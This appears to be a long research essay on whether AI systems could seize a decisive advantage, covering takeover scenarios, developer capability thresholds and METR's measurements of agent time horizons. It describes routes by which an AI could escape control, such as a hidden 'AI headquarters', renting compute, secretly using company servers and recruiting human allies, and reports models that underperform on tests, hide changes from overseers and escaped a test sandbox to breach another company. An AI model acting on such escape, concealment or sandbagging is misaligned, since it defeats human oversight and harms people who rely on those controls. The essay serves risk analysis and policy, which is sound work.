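Extra copies of an AI system help most when a computer can check the answer quickly. A thousand copies can each try a different repair to a program and keep one that passes the tests. If it takes a year to find out whether a plan was good, a system with a thousand plans still has to choose one before it knows. If such choices take up a tenth of a project's time and cannot be divided among copies, the project will still take at least a tenth of its original time, however many copies do the rest. How well current systems make these choices is a separate question, but if they make them badly, adding copies with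 the same weakness would not fix it.

Research might not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, even if all were competent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that published more papers. That result concerns human researchers, who can read only a small part of their field's output, whereas AI copies could read much more. However, Vaid's agents readily adopted whatever approach was endorsed in the record, which is a bad sign for a workforce that needs to explore unpopular ideas.

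### Authority that people hand over

The copies run on computers that somebody owns and could switch off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for them, but expects a large population to find a way around it. He suggests they could set up an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might persuade or pay human allies to rent the property, or secretly use a company's servers while making them appear to do ordinary work. If people allowed only a few AI systems to run, one that escaped could rent the computing power that everyone else left unused. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a copy working at 10 tokens per second would cost about $3,200 a year, and $10 billion would pay for about three million copies for a year.

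These methods depend on persuasion, hacking and concealment. Having many copies would help with all three, since the system could approach more people and search more software for flaws. But it would also have more chances to be caught, so even with many copies it would still need some ability to act against opposition.

A system might need much less of that ability if people gave it authority. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group could use AI to seize a state. A leader who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems loyal only to the leader had taken over those jobs, nobody would be left to refuse. Developers could also build secret loyalties into systems that others would later trust, or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The last route relies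 on great ability, but the first does not, because a system that already issues a garrison's orders doesn't need to break into its computers or persuade its officers.

In these scenarios a person ends up in power, at least at first. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. The ability an AI needs to take over therefore depends partly on how much authority people have already given it.

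Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They divide a loss of control into two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to the loss of control. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can do.

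Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their methods from existing engineering practice. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, audits check for problems before and during use, and designers can make important actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or that a company requiring such approval would lose business to a less careful competitor.

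They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In some of the published persuasion tests they discuss, participants stood to lose nothing, and in others they stood to lose little, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. If the prediction is right, an AI system would have trouble recruiting people to help overthrow their own government. It might still hire people who believed they were doing an ordinary job, and the human allies Karnofsky describes could benefit from helping it.

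This is a strong argument that power does not automatically follow from ability, but it is weaker as a forecast that people will withhold power from capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. However, a ruler who wants obedient soldiers has different incentives from a company that wants reliable software, and their essay explicitly leaves out military AI. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology, so safety depends more on defences.

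The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects an earlier step in the argument. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present judgments about what it cannot do will no longer matter. If so, limits that constrain today's systems might not constrain later ones. But this reply relies on a very large increase in ability, so it does not support the claim that numbers and access can make up for limited ability.

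### Factories, repairs and rivals

Even a system with many copies and wide authority would depend on a physical economy. Copies could design a drone factory quickly, but constructing it and supplying it with machine tools and electricity would take longer. The dependence on human maintenance that RAND pointed out would matter most in an open conflict with humans, because the people who replace parts and keep the power on in the system's data centres could stop working.

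Other AI systems may be a larger obstacle. Karnofsky considers the objection that no system could win if many companies and governments had AI, and answers that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This answer works only if the AIs take the same side. AIs that continue to serve a rival government would add to the opposition.

Rivals could also attack early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. A state that saw another approaching dominance could sabotage its training runs through cyberattacks or even bomb its data centres. The paper calls this threat "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and argues that it already restrains the leading AI powers.

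The historical examples in Hendrycks and colleagues only weakly support this. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals. Sabotage also requires somebody to notice the threat, which would be difficult if an AI system's growing operation looked like a finance company renting servers.

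### Could a short lead decide a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks rivals might not have time to respond. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a few months might be enough. His main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the US-led coalition had weapons that he estimates were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

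The Gulf War comparison depends on turning a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or slightly more than ten times the normal speed. At exactly ten times, a country that starts a year before its rival makes ten years of progress while the rival makes one, and so gains nine years. A three-year lead would gain it 27 years, which fits the comparison, but a three-month lead would gain it only a little over two. Gaining 20 years from a six-month lead would require research to run about 41 times as fast as normal.

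The weapons would then have to be built and used. The coalition in 1991 already had aircraft, guided bombs and people trained to use them, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Aschenbrenner assumes that robots will build more robot factories, but acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow progress. When he considers a lead of only a few months, he relies more on superhuman hacking, smaller drone swarms and biological weapons. Hacking would require much less manufacturing, but it would have to disable an opponent's forces before they could retaliate.

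Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can defeat others but must still fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to. The Gulf War is evidence only for the first. Aschenbrenner suggests that AI could make the second possible by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and greatly improving missile defence. He mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. By that figure three got through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. An attacker would therefore need a much higher success rate, and could not safely test the whole plan in advance.

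A lead of one to three years may not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor write that rival states can match the most advanced AI within months, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the leading American models unless security improves. A very fast takeoff could still make a lead of months matter, but that would again depend on exceptional ability.

Winning a war is also easier than gaining lasting control. The coalition fought in 1991 to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner's argument concerns states, which already have armies, factories and millions of people who obey their laws. An AI system would have to acquire these or gain control of a state that had them.

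## What would count as crossing the threshold?

No test of an AI system alone could show that it had gained a decisive advantage, because its prospects would depend on its opponents. The Iraqi army overran Kuwait within two days in August 1990, but the US-led coalition routed it the following February in the ground war that Aschenbrenner cites. The army's own strength had changed much less in that time than the strength of the forces opposing it.

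### The same system against different defenders

A simple contest formula shows how much the opposition matters. Let a be the attacker's strength, d the defender's strength, and m a number that sets how strongly a difference between them affects the result. The attacker's chance of success is

a^m / (a^m + d^m).

The figures below are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure a or d for an AI system and a government. They all use a = 10 for the attacker and m = 2.

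| Defender | d | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, without AI | 1 | 100/101, or about 99% |
| Has AI as good as the attacker's | 10 | 100/200, or 50% |
| Has equally good AI and controls the computers and electricity | 30 | 100/1,000, or 10% |

The AI system is identical in every row. What matters in the formula is the ratio of a to d. For a chance of success p, the attacker needs

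a/d = (p / (1 − p))^(1/m),

which for m = 2 means a lead of three to one for a 90% chance and about ten to one for 99%. If both sides double their strength, the odds stay the same. The value of m matters too. In the last row, the attacker's chance would be 25% with m = 1 and about 1% with m = 4.

The winner would also have to withstand later challenges. A system with a 90% chance of surviving each challenge would survive ten independent challenges only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance, it would survive all ten about 90% of the time. In practice, a winner might disarm its opponents, making later challenges easier to defeat, or it might provoke other states into an alliance.

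Developers already make assumptions about d. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives people who protect computer systems a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because the company expects automated defence to help if someone steals one. If defenders adopted these tools more slowly than the companies expect, the same models would be more dangerous. The world could even cross the threshold without any AI system improving, for example if a government put one in charge of its own defences.

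### A standard that moves

The "strategically superhuman" standard in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* compares an AI agent with the best groups of humans, who will have AI systems helping them. A reader of the post called the standard a moving goalpost and noted that AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever reaching it.

The author did not mind if the standard moved, because human strategic ability changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for instance, let people coordinate in new ways. The reader suggested that humanity might avoid the danger by keeping the standard ahead of AI. The author accepted this in principle but did not expect it to work, because AI systems could use many of the same improvements, and in the formula a tool that doubles both a and d gives no protection. The exceptions were improvements to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces or the genetic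 enhancement of children, which an AI system could not use.

The reply is right about tools that anyone can buy, but weaker for tools that defenders can keep to themselves. A bank can give a security model its private source code, its staff records and the authority to shut down a server, while an intruder starts without any of these. So the moving standard describes the danger correctly, but whether people can stay ahead of it depends on who has access to which tools, information and systems.

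A standard that changes over time is harder to write into a rule than a fixed one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a standard in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up in capability. The limits would rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety improves, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would show that its safeguards were adequate.

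### Catastrophe takes less than domination

Sotala's "major strategic advantage" is a lower threshold, because a system could cause a catastrophe even if it would very likely lose a struggle for control. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success against each of 20 targets, the outcomes are independent, and one success is enough for a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If domination required success against all 20, its chance would be 0.1^20, which is effectively zero. Real targets share software, suppliers and warnings, so successes would tend to occur together and the gap would be smaller, but a 90% chance of failure against each target still would not show that a system is safe.

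A system that only has to cause enormous damage does not need the abilities for keeping power afterwards. It still needs a destructive ability, some access, and enough concealment to act before anyone stops it. This threshold is still high, since few cyberattacks or disease outbreaks come close to the ten million deaths Sotala has in mind. AI companies mostly define their thresholds in terms of severe or catastrophic harm, which makes them closer to Sotala's threshold than to Bostrom's.

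### The thresholds that developers use

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. The table covers the main thresholds that are relevant to loss of control in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The security levels come from a RAND scale for protecting model weights.

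| Threshold | Wording in brief | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Evaluations of AI research ability; the observed or expected rate of progress | Much stronger security, logging of all critical AI development, and risk reports with outside review |
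| Anthropic: sabotage | AI with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely, irreversibly | Assessment of abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Regular risk reports; the developer should argue strongly that such sabotage will not happen |
| OpenAI: High | A model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Evaluations and expert judgment | Sufficient safeguards before release |
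| OpenAI: Critical, for cybersecurity | A model can attack many well-defended systems in new ways without human help | Evaluations and expert judgment | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Early warning evaluations; the company's own rate of progress | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
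| Google DeepMind: research automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | As above | As above, with security level 4 |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | A model can discover enough about its situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that it might significantly undermine human control | Early warning evaluations | Periodic risk assessments; more safeguards if needed |

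Anthropic's doubling test requires two years of progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, and passing the test would take an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because research also needs computers and time for experiments. Anthropic compares the new speed with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate that lasted at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work.

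In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the factors offsetting AI's contribution might continue, in which case progress would not speed up. The exclusion makes sense because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research at a company that had not met the doubling test. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The written definition also covers research on energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research.

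Anthropic's response to crossing the threshold would depend partly on its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the current version, Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The policy allows but does not require a pause if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor.

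OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity more concretely. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this level in two ways. Without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develop working attacks that use them. Or it can take a high-level goal, devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, and carry it out from start to finish.

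Even with this wording, experts were unsure whether a real incident crossed the threshold. During security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also reports that the threshold may require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Both readings fit the threshold's wording, which does not define "many" or "hardened".

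OpenAI resolved a later case more quickly. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections. A Critical rating therefore does not prevent a model's release. OpenAI was rewriting its framework during this period (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but it still rated Astra under the existing thresholds.

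OpenAI has been less definite about other abilities that matter for taking power. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists concealing capabilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and resisting shutdown as "research" categories, separate from the main tracked risks. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and quotes the old Critical level, which described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That was close to Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

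Google DeepMind identifies possible routes to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. It still has an exploratory level for manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company recommends no more than moderate security at this level because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

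Instrumental reasoning means working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. A model might reason that hiding a change from its overseers would help it finish a task. Earlier versions of the framework had critical levels for this, which Google DeepMind describes as exploratory in a post quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Version 3.1 instead has a single "tracked" level, the stealth and situational awareness threshold in the table. Tracked levels come before critical ones and have lighter requirements. A model at this level needs periodic risk assessments, but not the safety case that a critical level requires. The lighter requirements are reasonable if a model capable of basic evasion is still far from escaping determined oversight, but the tracked level's wording already concerns models that might "significantly" undermine human control.

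### Steps on the way to decisive action

Most of these thresholds concern research ability, and the cybersecurity level covers only one way to act against opposition. None describes a system that takes power and keeps it. Long-range planning and judgment count indirectly, since an AI system would need a good deal of both to replace an entire research staff.

A model can cross one of these thresholds without coming close to a decisive advantage. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, but people could still decide whether to release it, what access to give it and how closely to monitor it. Conversely, thousands of systems below every threshold could become hard to remove if governments and armies depended on them. Evaluators would miss this if they assessed each model separately.

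Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to covering such dependence. It depends on how much people rely on an AI system, how much access the system has and whether the damage would be reversible, as well as on what the system can do. In the near term, Anthropic applies it mainly to systems that work inside AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors or manipulate evidence about those successors' safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes another intermediate step by distinguishing minimal from robust "rogue deployments", meaning sets of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In both cases, the AI would still have to turn undetected activity into lasting power.

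Developers have good reason to measure these earlier steps, because nobody could respond to a decisive advantage once an AI system had gained it. The thresholds are best understood as warning signs, and some are much more useful than others.

### What makes a good warning sign

A warning has to arrive early enough for people to act on it. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, a company tests for it every six months, and preparing safeguards takes two months. In the worst case, the ability passes the alarm level just after a test, and the safeguards are ready eight months later. The ability doubles twice in that time, so the alarm has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If AI-assisted research shortened the doubling time to two months, the alarm would have to be set at a sixteenth.

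Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next assessment, and can adjust them if progress speeds up. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold buffer but dropped the fixed number in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

Some thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's acceleration level, give little warning because a model reaches them only after it has made AI progress substantially faster. Anthropic's doubling test counts progress that the company expects as well as progress it has observed, so it could provide an earlier warning if the company's forecasts are good. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR made the related criticism that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating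 it. METR recommended that the company report more leading indicators, but agreed that the models in question posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

A good warning sign should also be hard for a model to underperform on. Experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* showed that models sometimes score lower when they have a reason to, but a poor test can also lower scores. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Success on a difficult task is therefore stronger evidence than failure. OpenAI allowed for this by strengthening security as soon as it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. But abilities become harder to rule out as models improve. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed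 the research threshold then in force, it wrote that such judgments were becoming "more subjective than we would like".

Evidence from ordinary work can help, because a model has less opportunity to treat that work as a test. Google DeepMind uses its own rate of progress in AI research as evidence of this kind. But asking employees how much AI helps them is unreliable. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and because people have difficulty estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

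OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that involves no judgment by staff. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports, Pachocki wants companies to share limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens its perplexity is

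exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. It would be fairly hard for a model to fake during initial training, since that training directly rewards accurate prediction. Companies could compare results if they used the same text and allowed for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

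However, perplexity is not tied to a particular route to harm, since a model could get better at predicting text by learning more about chemistry, chess or medieval law. Perplexity would also be a poor guide to improvements from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolds. OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other tests. On its own, it would be better suited to pacing development than to detecting a specific danger.

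A warning sign is more useful when an AI developer can say what the ability would lead to. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. A year later, the company made that ability a checkpoint for further evaluation instead, because it had decided that the levels it had originally considered did not justify the stronger safeguards. The ability to replicate does not by itself show how a system would gain power, which supports the change, although a critic could see it as moving a threshold that had become inconvenient. The sabotage threshold is more specific about whom an AI system would deceive, which systems it could alter and what could result.

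The usefulness of any sign also depends on who assesses it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's framework refers to a "superhuman research-scientist" without explaining how this differs from the narrow superhuman abilities that models already have. It adds that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that DeepMind's framework also relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. A company with a commercial interest in the result can cross a vaguely worded threshold without anyone being able to prove it.

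Almost all these signs measure a, the strength of the AI system. To learn about the ratio of a to d, evaluators would need to include defenders in their tests. They could have a model attack a realistic copy of a company's network twice, first against a human security team and then against the same team with the best defensive AI available. If the attackers' success rate in the second exercise rose with each new generation of models, defenders would be falling behind even with AI on their side. They would learn this while they could still rebuild the network and try again.

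## Can current systems run long projects with good judgment?

Long-range planning is among the most closely measured of the abilities an AI system would need for decisive action, though it is measured only indirectly. METR gives AI agents tasks of very different lengths and estimates the length at which they begin to fail more often than they succeed. By that measure, the best agents of late 2026 can do about a week of a human expert's work. They do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, and a bid for power would consist largely of such tasks.

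### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. It starts from the idea that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. If so, the time a task takes a human expert should predict whether an agent can do it. Expert time was a good predictor on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks.

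METR pays skilled programmers to do the tasks and times them. In one task, which takes them about eight hours, they speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve for each agent, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can take the form

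p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a human needs and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h, the length at which its chance of success is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a convenient example because *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimates of its horizon at two levels of reliability. The horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply k = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

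| Required success rate | GPT-5 | A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same k |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 8.5 minutes |

The bottom row only illustrates the shape of the curve. One of METR's researchers explains in late-2025 notes on the method's limits that the existing tasks are not enough to fit a 99% horizon. Fitting one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% figure is not a separate measurement, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and middle independently.

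Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust the 80% figure. Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Because difficulty barely changes with length in this range, a small change in the success rate can shift the horizon a lot. GPT-5's 25-minute horizon falls within this range.

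Still, reliability matters a great deal in carrying out a strategy. According to the same METR notes, some tasks are not worth automating below a 98% success rate, especially when errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot. A programming agent can usually try again after a failure, but an agent that offers a bribe to the wrong official may not get a second attempt.

The horizon measures how much human work an agent can replace, but people also misread it as the time the agent can work alone. An agent that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a human would.

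### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy. *Time Horizon 1.1* had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a human at least eight hours. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in February, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

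Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 to either eight hours or 20 hours.

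*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on November 20, is METR's answer to this problem. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

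At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, would have multiplied it by a little over three. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 1.1 results, attributed a similar tenfold pace to rapid growth in reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

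Even specialists have guessed too low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By March, she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best models reached about 40 hours, roughly a working week and in the upper part of her range, more than a month before the end of the year.

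The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be as little as 17 hours or as much as 92. The growth rate could also be biased if METR recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

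Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in horizons required less improvement than the chart suggests. This matters less for recent growth, because Fithian also found that above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

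METR's update includes some judgment tasks. In one, models design new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs. A designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

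News reports also give less favourable accounts of this result. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which conflicts with METR's quoted rating. Newsroom America itself reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. That report and the rating could both be right if a design can pass the bar without being useful. Either way, the best models have improved at the task but are not yet designing tests that METR would want to adopt.

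In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Politics and war, like philosophy, require people to recognise bad arguments without an answer key. METR had started testing such abilities before the update. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 partly with LMCA, a test of conceptual reasoning, and Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). But METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, and used its own tests as a supplement.

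Tests of commercial work show that AI agents are improving quickly but still fail often. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

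Results on freelance projects are some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond programming puzzles, because an automatic test cannot settle whether a client should accept a piece of work. But a freelance project usually comes with a brief, so the client has already decided what needs doing. Producing a good product video on request does not show that an agent could determine whether the company needed a video, a lower price or a different product.

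In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on some of its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, which covers a wide range of benchmarks.

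In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This is weak evidence that AI systems can't make those decisions well, since a company might leave them to people even if an AI system could.

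OpenAI's follow-up in November is more informative about what agents can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Within the same company, the same kind of agent succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

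### How large is the gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare each company's 80% horizon on real tasks (the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability) with the horizon METR's method would be expected to give for the same models. The expected horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam's figures imply that the real horizon is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

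Those numbers look almost incompatible with agents finishing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, but both can be right if success at OpenAI depends less on a task's length than on its type. An agent that is very good at some types of task and very bad at others will fail a fair share of short tasks and still complete many long ones. Its 80% horizon would be very short, which would understate what it can do in its strong areas.

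Impossible or badly described tasks would have a similar effect, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Suppose that nobody can complete 15% of the tasks employees assign, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea does not work. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, so part of the difference between the two horizons may come from the tasks rather than the agents.

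That does not refute Naam's point, because real projects are full of missing files and ideas that do not work. A capable employee notices these problems and asks someone or changes the plan. A system pursuing a distant goal would have to do the same, often with no one to ask. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate practical ability, but the factor of 33 depends too heavily on the choice of an 80% threshold to show by how much.

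### Why training would favour checkable work

Software can automatically reward a model for writing a working program, so the model can make millions of attempts during reinforcement learning. Mathematics also suits this kind of training, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in the field. Choosing a research direction suits it less well, because the result may take a year to arrive, and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good.

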